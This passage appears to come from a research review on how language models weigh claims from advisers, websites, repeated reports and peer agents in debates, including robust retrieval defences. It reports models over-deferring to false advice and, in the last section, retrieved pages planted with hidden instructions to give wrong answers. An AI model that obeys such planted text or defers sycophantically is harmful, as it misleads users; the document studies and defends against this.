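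Thirty identical answers show that a model repeats itself, not that its prior is narrow. Xu and colleagues got a better indication by asking about related facts, such as other events in Viana's career. They then exposed four models to a single misleading message from a peer. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points on facts for which the model also knew the related facts well, and by 23 to 29 points on facts it knew in isolation. A system could use a test like this one to estimate the prior spread, τ.

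As in the dam example, two reasoners who give the same answer can react very differently to the same claim if their spreads differ. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) likewise distinguishes the content of a language model's belief from the weight of evidence behind it. The models it covers include GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Advice from a source that is guessing

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports probably the purest test of "no idea" testimony. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told it which latitude another language model had picked and how accurate that model was. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.

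Some of the advice came with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is random chance in a choice between two options and was labeled that way in the prompt. The noise probability, ε, is therefore 1, and the advice should have no effect.

It changed a great deal. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched to the adviser's answer in most cases unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Below that level it nearly always gave way, and above it, it quickly became stubborn. A Bayesian switches only when the adviser is more likely to be right than the reasoner was, so the level at which Gemma stopped switching shows how accurate it treated the adviser as being:

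| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Accuracy implied by Gemma's switching | ε as stated | ε as implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 92% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 96% | 0.6 | 0.08 |

The last two columns correct for guessing, since half of all guesses are right by chance. Gemma treated a coin toss like a source that knows the answer more than half the time and guesses otherwise.

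Some switching would happen without any advice, because the model picks its words partly at random and reacts to small changes in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues measured this by blanking out the adviser's answer. The reported averages imply that Gemma then changed its answer about 12% of the time, compared with 85% when it saw opposing advice (averaged over all stated accuracies). Random sampling can't explain much of the switching near a calibrated confidence of 0.77 either, because at the researchers' settings the model would repeat an answer with that confidence about 98% of the time if it saw the first prompt again.

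Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. The figures were 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o, and 3.40 and 1.26 for a larger version of Gemma. These ratios don't show how far advice moved confidence in the 50% condition, where the correct movement is zero.

A model that overrates the adviser would show some of this imbalance, because confidence can't rise above 100%. Suppose the model is 90% sure of its answer and treats an adviser who is right 70% of the time as if they were right 90% of the time. Agreement then moves its confidence 1.6 times as far as it should, and disagreement moves it 3.8 times as far. But agreeing advice had almost the correct effect on Gemma and GPT-4o, so overrating the adviser is unlikely to be the full explanation. Kumaran and colleagues suggest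 that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential. They add that plain flattery doesn't fit well, since a flatterer should overreact to agreement too.

Gemma switched its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate, as it should. But there was no level of accuracy at which it ignored the advice entirely.

### Seeing its own first answer

In those trials the researchers had hidden Gemma's first answer from it. When they left the answer visible, Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time instead of 85%, and it never changed its answer when it got no advice. Showing it the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21.

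A Bayesian would gain nothing from this, because the first answer came from knowledge the model still has. Counting it again is the same mistake as counting a copied web page as a second source.

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was merely repeating text. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer about 75% of the time but its real answers only 9% of the time, so its choice still depended on the question. They also ran a version of the latitude test in which the prompt attributed the answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time whether or not it was visible, so the protective effect of seeing an answer depended on the answer appearing to be Gemma's own.

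In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers are usually still in the input. A model that searches before it answers has no earlier answer to keep, which resembles the hidden condition, where false advice did the most harm. Developers can also insert text under the assistant's role, and a false figure placed there might be as hard to correct as an answer the model gave itself, at least on questions the model can't easily check.

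The effect varies between models. With no advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 35% of the time when that answer was hidden and under 1% of the time when it was visible. With opposing advice, seeing the answer made little difference, and GPT-4o switched 88% of the time when it was hidden and 84% when it was visible.

### Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones

Web pages don't come with a stated accuracy, so a model has to judge their reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on this in about 670,000 trials. In each trial, the model first gave a numerical answer to a question, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. The researchers then told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked it to answer again. That figure was the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.

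They used 132 real news sites, with reliability scores that combine ratings from several groups, and scored the models on three properties. *Source discernment* is the rank correlation between how far a model's answer moves and how reliable the site is. *Truth discernment* is the rank correlation between how far the answer moves and how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer. Both run from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 means no correlation. *Correct defence* is how often a model keeps a correct first answer when shown a false claim. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed that a model should do well on all three.

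| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

A site's reliability had almost no effect on the models. When the same claim came from a more reliable and a less reliable site, GPT-5 moved further in response to the more reliable one 51% of the time, counting ties as half. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but its effect was still tiny. Larger and newer models usually did better on truth discernment and correct defence, but not on source discernment, where GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o.

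The models might have had good reason to ignore the claim's source if the claim looked like hearsay. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two of the smaller models, telling them that the models themselves had found the figure on the site through a web search, but source discernment stayed near zero.

Truth discernment is harder to interpret, because no reasoner has direct knowledge of the truth. If a model's first answer is right, more distant claims do more harm. A plain Gaussian reasoner, which always moves a fixed share of the way towards a claim, would get the worst possible score on such questions, and a reasoner that rejected outliers would do better. But if the first answer is far off, the true figure is an outlier, and rejecting it lowers the score. Truth discernment therefore depends on how good the model's first answers are. It can't replace a plot of movement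 against distance, which would show directly whether movement rises and then falls, as it would under the mixture.

The models made the best use of claims on the question sets where their first answers were most accurate, as one would expect from the mixture (the correlation was 0.58 across 65 pairs of model and question set). Overall, when a model changed a wrong answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it (22.1% of all trials, against 21.3%).

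GPT-4o kept a correct answer 87% of the time in this study but only 33% of the time in ClashEval. The two studies used different questions and also presented the false claims differently. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues supplied a whole document and told the model to use it, while Ashkinaze and colleagues supplied one sentence in a conversation that already contained the model's own answer. The rate at which a model accepts false claims therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

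Newer models do discount hearsay. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a situation, a conclusion and one new sentence. For instance, if people are holding umbrellas on a wet street, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby would make that less likely. The new sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups.

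This looks only partly like discounting for a higher ε. In many of the set-ups, the hearsay wording also made models more likely to move the wrong way, which no value of ε would cause. The size of the discount can't be judged either, because nobody knows how far a rational reader should move on hearing about the festival.

According to Jhang's survey of earlier work, models defer more to answers that the prompt attributes to a human expert, and prefer institutions to individuals and social media, although repetition can reverse that preference. In Turkish, where verb endings can mark hearsay, people consistently discount claims marked this way, while models respond erratically and often in the wrong direction. Together with the Gemma results, these findings suggest that models respond to explicit labels, such as "70% accuracy" or "expert", but that the name of an actual website has little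 effect on them.

A speaker's motives matter as well as their competence. A company that built a dam may know its height exactly and still have a reason to exaggerate. *Under the Influence* (2026) applies the psychological idea of vigilance to AI agents. Vigilance includes monitoring the motives of people who try to influence you. The paper cites evidence that people find research less credible once they learn it was privately funded. A higher ε would model this suspicion poorly, because the listener has reason to expect an error in one direction and should find an unflattering admission from the same company more credible than usual.

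### Judging a source and using the judgement

A model might ignore reliability because it can't identify reliable sites, or because it can but doesn't use that information when updating. To distinguish these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before updating. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models judged reliability moderately well. The size of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published scores.

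Both problems are therefore present. The two correlations would have been the same if the models' ratings had been perfect, and the second would have been close to 1 if the models had fully applied their ratings. Even 0.46 is probably an overestimate, because the prompt had just told the models to move further for more reliable sites.

Kawada and Kellis found a much larger gap between how models judged a proposed answer and whether they used it. They asked models whether the answer was valid, and separately gave them the same answer while the models were solving the problem. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93 to 100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected when asked directly, and in some scientific problems the rate reached 99.4%. Longer deliberation reduced adoption in one model, the one that used its own checks.

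They could also read the verdict on a proposal from Llama's internal activity, but altering that activity left the final answer practically unchanged. In Gemma, the corresponding change did affect the answer. So a model may hold something like a low trust weight that doesn't influence what it says. Anyone who plans to have a model estimate ε therefore can't assume that the model will act on its estimate.

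### Prompts that ask for more care

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the plain question with four longer prompts. Asking the model to think step by step improved two of the measures related to truth. Asking it to decide first whether its original answer had been correct, and to keep that answer if so, improved correct defence. Asking for a reliability rating improved source discernment, as intended.

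The last prompt framed the task as "a Bayesian updating problem", with the model's previous answer as the prior and the source's reliability as the strength of the evidence. Source discernment rose, but truth discernment fell, because the models updated too much and abandoned more of their correct answers.

This result is weaker evidence against Bayesian methods than it seems. The researchers prompted the model to "update significantly" for a highly reliable source and gave no role to how surprising the claim was. A model that followed the prompt would have had no reason to reject an outlier from a respected site. The researchers also paired claims with sites at random, so reliable sites in their data were no more accurate than unreliable ones. Considering reliability is sensible in the real world, but it could not make the answers more accurate in this test.

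Recent models can compute posteriors when given a well-defined problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. With reasoning, they reach nearly exact posteriors and stay consistent over ten pieces of evidence, and when they can run code, they can handle posteriors that have no exact formula. They would still have to decide what the likelihood should be for an ordinary web page, which is harder.

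Simple changes of wording can matter just as much. Wu and colleagues tried three instructions with GPT-4. The strict one told the model to rely only on the document, the standard one to use the document, and the loose one to consider the document but "use your reasonable judgment". Under the loose instruction, the model adopted fewer of the documents' answers, and its confidence in its own answers did more to reduce adoption.

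They also tried a rule that needs no instruction. It compares the probability the model assigns to its answer with the document and to its answer without it, and keeps the more probable answer, after adjusting for the tendency of a document to make nearly any answer look probable. Among cases where either GPT-4o or the document was right, but not both, this raised accuracy from 62% to 75%. Errors from trusting a wrong document fell from 30% of these cases to 11%, while errors from rejecting a right one rose from 2% to 9%. The Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture makes the same trade, because it discounts surprising claims even when they are true.

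### Limits of single-claim tests

A model that repeats a false claim may be following its instructions. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage, but it is the right answer only if the question is who held the office according to the passage, not who holds it today.

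*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models with real web documents on health, averaging over 2,000 words, instead of altered numbers. The prompt told the models to answer from the document. GPT-4o answered 78% of the yes-or-no questions correctly with no document and 65% with a wrong one, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from 80% to 42%. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have scored zero with wrong documents, so GPT-4.1 mini's 42% could indicate resistance as easily as gullibility.

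Whether a model accepts a false claim also depends on how researchers write it. Huang's review describes tests that swap one name for another in a passage, and tests that build a coherent alternative account around the false answer. Models are much more receptive to the second kind when it is the only account they see. The mixture's formula for a single claim can't represent this effect, because it uses a number and an error spread but not the argument around them.

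Most of the false numbers in these studies carry information about the true value, whereas the mixture's uniform component treats an unreliable claim as unrelated to the truth. If the false claim is one and a half times the true dose, for example, a model that knows nothing about the drug would do well to move toward it. Numerical tests with false values drawn at random from a wide range would match the theory more closely and would show whether a claim's influence falls to zero.

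Most of the tests also record only one answer, which would make it hard to score a model that responded to a two-peaked posterior by mentioning both values. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) addresses this by giving models a text that argues for a wrong answer and checking whether they show signs of noticing the conflict, as well as whether they defer or push back.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't fully solve the problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. If so, a model's stated confidence after a false claim is a poor measure of the spread of its posterior.

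A model that sees only one claim also can't learn that a source is unreliable or compare sources. Deployed systems usually retrieve several pages. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o took the wrong value in 38% of the cases where it had been right, down from 58% in the matching test with one document. When they used a correct document instead of the altered one, adding the four documents lowered its accuracy slightly, from 94% to 92%.

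## Experiments with several sources and several agents

A system that retrieves several pages or consults several models must decide how much evidence each additional agreeing claim adds. Under the Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture, a second independent source for a surprising claim is strong evidence, while a copy of the first source adds nothing. In experiments with repeated claims, many language models respond more to the copy than to the independent source.

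### Repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts so that the models could not answer from prior knowledge. Each prompt contained two small tables about a fictional person, building or event, identical except for one value, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose which value was right. The researchers attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person, and measured how far this changed the probability of each answer. They tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders.

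The models ranked the sources consistently, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. A broad label such as "government agency" therefore has an effect, although the names of real news sites hardly affected the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested.

Repetition overrode this preference. With a government agency on one side and social media on the other, the researchers strengthened the social media claim in three ways:

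| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

All 13 models came to prefer the social media claim with either kind of repeated table, but they kept their preference for the government when two names appeared above one table.

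Printing one user's table twice adds no independent evidence, so it should have had no effect. Two users might be independent sources, although their tables were identical word for word and the prompt didn't say where they got their figures. Whether or not they were independent, it shouldn't matter if the prompt printed the table once under both names or twice. The models reacted about five times as strongly when the table was repeated without a new source as when a source was added without repeating the table.

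An instruction that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they further trained a small Gemma model to answer the same way with and without the repeat, and added a prompt about credibility. In one comparison, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government.

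These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a similar test that included two stronger models. They showed each model 80 false claims about invented people, reported by invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share that each model accepted.

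| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A reader who learns that three reports are reprints of one story should treat them as one report, so the note should have brought each model's acceptance rate back to its figure in the first column. The note barely changed the results for Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, but none when given three reports and the note that they came from one source. It may have treated the note as evidence that the story was false.

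Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Different wordings don't show that reports are independent, because a language model can reword a story in seconds. Copying is also common. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues matched 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet.

The best current models can count dependent reports correctly if the prompt describes the dependence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) set a problem in which two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt gives the correlation between one source's errors. Three agreeing reports from that source are worth three independent reports if its errors are independent, 1.7 if their correlation is 0.3, and one if the reports are exact copies.

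When the errors were independent, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once made their answers worse by almost exactly the error that the rule introduces, so their answers must have been almost exactly right without it. The same instruction helped a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, even when the errors were independent, and it helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies. A blanket rule against double counting can therefore harm a model that already counts sources correctly. With ordinary web pages, however, the model would have to guess how correlated the errors are.

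### Debates in which some agents have read something false

Developers sometimes have several agents discuss a question before answering, hoping the agents will catch one another's mistakes. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some agents have read a false passage but none intends to deceive. They used three open-weight models (Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS) and three kinds of task: filling a gap in a sentence, judging whether an action is ethical, and answering factual questions that take several steps.

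A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler typically lowered it by 6 points at most. Rewriting the false passage as a rumour, propaganda or satire made little difference.

Becker and colleagues then had three agents debate, after giving the passage to none, one, two or all of them. If only one agent has read the passage, the other two can outvote it without any discussion, so a good result doesn't prove that debate works. For a matched baseline, they therefore drew three separate answers from the same model, supplied the passage for the same number of them, and took the majority answer.

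With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this baseline, and on the ethical questions it was 7 to 12 points worse when the agents voted. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the baseline by up to 24 points under voting and up to 29 under "consensus", where the last speaker's answer counts. GLM and GPT-OSS gained on every kind of question, but Llama only on some.

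A majority vote, like the median in Huber's model, fails once half the reports are bad. Discussion can do better because an agent that has resisted the false passage can explain why. On the gap-filling questions, giving one agent a relevant true passage helped the group 48 to 81% as much as giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25 to 28% as much harm as giving it to all three. But when all three had read the false passage, the group scored 16 to 45 points lower after debate than a single agent that had read nothing.

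The misinformed agent drew more switches towards its answer because it disagreed with its peers more often. It disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93% of cases, compared with 7 to 39% for an uninformed agent. Although it had a passage to cite, agents that disagreed with it were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other dissenting peer. Per debate, there were 0.17 to 0.53 switches towards the misinformed agent's answer and 0.03 to 0.15 towards an uninformed peer's.

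The comparison makes the listeners look slightly better than they are, because an uninformed agent that dissents is usually right and should be more persuasive. Speaking order also mattered a great deal. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. The mixture would not justify this difference, since the order in which sources report is not evidence of whether they know the answer.

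### Why an agent changes its answer

An agent in a debate may adopt a peer's position because the peer holds it or because the peer gave reasons, but it might also have changed its answer if asked again without hearing from the peer.

To separate these causes, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer. It did so once with nothing from its peers, once with their answers, and once with their answers and reasoning. The table sorts the resulting 5,200 cases by the least a copy had to see to change its answer.

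| What changed the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' bare answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers with reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases the answer never changed, and 143 fitted none of these categories.

37% of the answers changed with no peer involved, so an experiment that counted every change as peer influence would greatly overstate that influence. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the question was repeated, 29% changed after the model saw peers' bare answers. That figure may still be a little high, since an answer that stays the same after one repetition might change after the next. The rates also depend heavily on the model. Asking again changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's.

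The changes that required reasons were no better than the rest. They turned slightly more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether the agents had read each other's reasoning or only reconsidered alone.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured influence on a finer scale, using the odds a model gave to a peer's answer over its own. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's bare answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8 on average, and the peer's reasoning without the answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. In the table, bare answers account for twice as many changes as reasons do, but the two results are not directly comparable. Hao and colleagues credited reasons only with the changes that bare answers had failed to produce, whereas Batra and colleagues tested each part of the message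 separately, and the two studies used different models.

A bad reason can still persuade a model. In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had a single peer propose a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time when the peer only named the answer, 78% when the peer added generic text that didn't address the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but mistaken argument. With Qwen3-Plus, the generic text raised adoption from 23% to 36%, but asserting that the answer was correct raised it just as much. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the generic text lowered adoption from 20% to 12%. The mistaken argument misled all three models most often.

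The mixture can't represent the effect of an argument. It treats a report as an answer with some probability of being noise, but an argument can make the answer itself look more probable. If a model argues fluently for a guess, the listener may abandon the prior that would have made the guess look unlikely.

The reasons an agent gives for changing its answer are poor evidence of why it changed. Batra and colleagues stopped agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. In Qwen, 65% of the changes that followed a debate had already happened by this point, compared with 22% of the changes made by agents reconsidering alone. When three agents argue for the same answer in a transcript, two of them may therefore have adopted the third's answer first and justified it afterwards.

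Descriptions of the peer did affect its influence, mostly in a reasonable way. Saying it had a strong record on such questions rather than a poor one multiplied the odds on its answer by 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama 3.1 and 6.7 in Gemma 4. Calling it a professor rather than a member of the public had a much smaller effect, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise finds that models follow a false claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rises. Gemma 3 did the same in the latitude tests.

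### A warning as a crude increase in ε

Becker and colleagues also added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and telling the agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting and up to 28 under consensus. Under voting, it helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and question type. With one misinformed agent, it helped only where the other two had not already decided the outcome.

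In terms of the mixture, the sentence raises ε, but crudely, because nobody chose the new value and it applies equally to a national survey and an anonymous web page. Unlike a higher ε alone, the sentence also reminds the agent to use what it already knows, and models tend to give their priors too little weight.

Raising ε should also reduce accuracy in some cases, since it discounts true claims that the model finds surprising. Becker and colleagues found no significant loss when the passage was true, with changes between −6 and +3 points under voting, but a real loss could easily be that small. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly by itself, and is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. A higher ε would protect four right answers from false passages for every wrong answer that it stops a true passage from correcting. A gain of 18 points with false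 passages would therefore come with a loss of 4 or 5 points with true ones, which is hard to detect with fewer than 200 questions.

On those assumptions, the warning improves accuracy only if more than a fifth of the passages are false. Every passage in the experiment's misleading condition was false, which is the most favourable case for the warning.

Hao and colleagues tested something similar in a less favourable case. They took the 20% of their cases in which GPT-4o seemed most likely to follow its peers, and gave it a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points, but switches from a wrong answer to a right one fell by 2.1, and accuracy showed no detectable change. The prompt discounted every peer equally, so it reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. Only 37% of the first answers in these disagreements were right, so both the agent and its peers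 were usually wrong.

A more elaborate defence did worse than the one-sentence warning. Becker and colleagues added a verifier, an extra agent that read the debate and listed its unsupported claims before the vote. The verifier changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on the ethical questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 or 8 points. They note that the agents received the verifier's list only after stating their solutions.

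### How often different models make the same mistake

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, analyzed the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched a third of the time. On another, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Comparing two models' answers on the first leaderboard would therefore expose 40% of their joint errors, down from 67% if their mistakes were random.

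When models were wrong, those from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models did too, even when they had nothing obvious in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on exam questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

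Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question that all four models in the study answered with D, although the official answer is B. The true rates of shared error are therefore probably somewhat lower than measured.

A standard formula treats n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ = 0.39 for nine models from seven developers, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

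*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to newer models that judged which of two responses was better. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used a related method for models that classified software.

| Models | Number | Independent equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers | 9 | 2.2 | Kohli |
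| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Models classifying software packages | 5 | 1.6 | *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* |
| Copies of one small model after 12 rounds of debate | 3 | 1.02–1.07 | Batra and colleagues |
| The same copies after 12 rounds of reconsidering alone | 3 | 1.7–2.1 | Batra and colleagues |

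GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would, so when one was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, rather than 8%. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone, whereas a majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

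Correlated errors affect a Bayesian's conclusions more than one might guess from the table. Suppose that three models, each right 92% of the time on yes-or-no questions, all say yes. If their errors are independent, this multiplies the odds on the claim by about 1,500. Suppose instead that the three share a single answer 56% of the time and otherwise answer independently, which is a simple way to produce a correlation of 0.56. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by only 19, compared with 11.5 for one model alone. For a claim that started at 5%, the posterior is 50% after three such answers and 38% after one, but a reasoner who assumed the three were independent would arrive at 98.8%.

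Kohli observed the same problem directly. When all nine models agreed on how two sentences were logically related, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. People often disagree about such sentences, so this task may exaggerate the problem.

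Agreement is much better evidence on some other tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, and were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Two of those six were grading artefacts. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. The models shared a convention, like the websites that measured dams from their foundations, and a fifth model with that convention would have agreed with them.

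Maths problems have a huge number of possible wrong answers, so two models that each make a random slip will rarely reach the same one. In the notation used for the dam's designer, the probability a that a guesser would give a particular answer is tiny. It is much larger for a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong option, because models that get the question wrong will often choose that option. This is another reason for a system to ask other models open questions.

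It can also choose models that fail differently. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier (the most capable) models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the independent equivalent, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, because a simple majority counts the votes of weak and strong judges equally.

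Once agents discuss a question, their answers lose whatever independence they had. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by at most about one point over a vote on the agents' first answers. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3 to 7 points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone. Kawada and Kellis found that a wrong answer is most persuasive to a model that already considered it likely, so copies of one model are especially prone to this. A system that treats agreement as evidence should therefore record each agent's answer before showing that agent any of the others.

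## Tests of systems built to discount sources

Most systems built to discount unreliable text first record each answer separately, and a program outside the model then combines the answers by a rule. The Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture could serve as that rule. It could also be applied when the model judges its documents before answering, or when developers train the model. None of the tested systems closest to these designs uses the mixture, so they give only indirect evidence about it.

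A system built to discount sources can err by accepting false claims or by rejecting true corrections. A low rate of accepted falsehoods means little without the rate of rejected corrections, because a system that ignored every document would never accept a false claim from one. Studies of retrieval usually plant false pages to measure the first error and rarely measure the second. The best substitute for that missing measurement is the system's accuracy when no false pages are planted.

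### Answering from each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model answers the question once for each retrieved page, seeing only that page, so one false page can corrupt only one of these answers. A program then extracts keywords from each answer, keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone.

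A second version works word by word. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives after reading each page. If no word has a clear lead, it uses the word the model would have chosen without any pages. A page can add at most 1 to a word's total, however confident it sounds, so its influence is capped, as it is in Huber's estimator. The fallback resembles the mixture's return to the prior.

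Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on questions about recent news, with one planted page among ten. Ordinary retrieval gave the planted answer 80% of the time, the keyword version 15% and the word-by-word version 11%. With no planted page, their accuracies were 69%, 71% and 62%. Mistral got only 8% of these questions right without any pages, so nearly every right answer came from the pages. The keyword version therefore seems to reject few true claims that appear on several pages. But it would reject a true correction found on only one page, since it treats such a page like a planted one.

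Xiang and colleagues could prove, for 38% of the news questions, that the keyword version would answer correctly no matter what a single planted page contained. They could not prove this for any of the questions when five of the ten pages were corrupted. The median similarly fails once half the reports are bad.

Reducing pages to keywords also loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages. The system gets a separate answer from each page, uses a second model to find which answers contradict each other, and looks for the largest set of pages whose answers don't conflict. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with pages higher in the search results. The system then answers from that set.

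The table gives the scores of GPT-4o mini with ten pages. In the attacks, one page contained hidden instructions to give a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues report similar results for pages that simply state something false.

| Task and condition | Ordinary retrieval | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, honest pages | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| Short questions, attack on first page | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
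| Short questions, attack on tenth page | 41.0 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
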